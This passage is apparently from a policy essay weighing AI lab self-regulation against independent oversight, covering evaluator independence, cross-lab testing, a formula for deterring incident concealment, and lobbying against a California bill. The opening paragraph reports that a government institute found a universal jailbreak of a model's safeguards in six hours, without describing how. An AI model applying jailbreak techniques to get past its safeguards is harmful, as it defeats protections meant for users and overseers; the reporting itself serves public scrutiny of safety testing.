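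Even a well-paid, independent and secure evaluator can't stop a launch. In April the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well have worked, but OpenAI still decided how much checking was enough.

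### The case for letting labs police themselves

The best argument for self-regulation is that lab staff understand their models better than any official does, and have often found faults that nobody outside the labs was looking for. They can also be fair about competitors. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

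Labs can also move faster than legislatures. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei promised it. *The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, warns that AI's complexity and speed will make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules in time. The essay argues that governments should therefore catch up, but a defender of self-regulation can use the same point, since a law that specified the best safety test of 2024 would now require labs to run an obsolete one.

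Regulation might also make labs more secretive, because a large fine for each admission gives them a reason to hide incidents. Suppose the fine for an incident is A, and a lab that hides it pays an extra penalty C if regulators find out, which happens with probability p. Owning up costs A. Hiding it costs p(A + C) on average. So honesty is cheaper only if

C > A(1 − p)/p

To deter concealment when regulators would discover half of hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed the fine for the incident itself. If they would discover one in ten, it has to be more than nine times the fine. This is a good reason to punish concealment much more heavily than failure, and to send in inspectors, who make discovery more likely. It is a weaker reason to have no penalties, because a lab that faces no fine can still avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

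The defence is right that regulators are often weak, but companies have helped keep them weak. Pistor (2024) describes how the technology industry, including Google, "lobbied fiercely" against a California bill that would have held developers accountable for critical harms, such as those causing at least $500 million of damage. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which became law a year later, requires less. Some of the objections to the earlier bill may have been sound, but an industry that helps defeat a law can't fairly cite the lack of law as proof that only the industry can regulate itself.

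Labs' expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests and write the detailed procedures, which officials would probably do badly. It isn't a reason to let a lab pick its inspector, edit the inspector's report or decide whether a poor result matters. A law could leave the technical work with labs and take those three decisions away from them. It could give a public body the job of assigning evaluators from an approved list, limit redactions to fixed categories, and require a lab to respond to serious findings before it releases a model or uses it internally.
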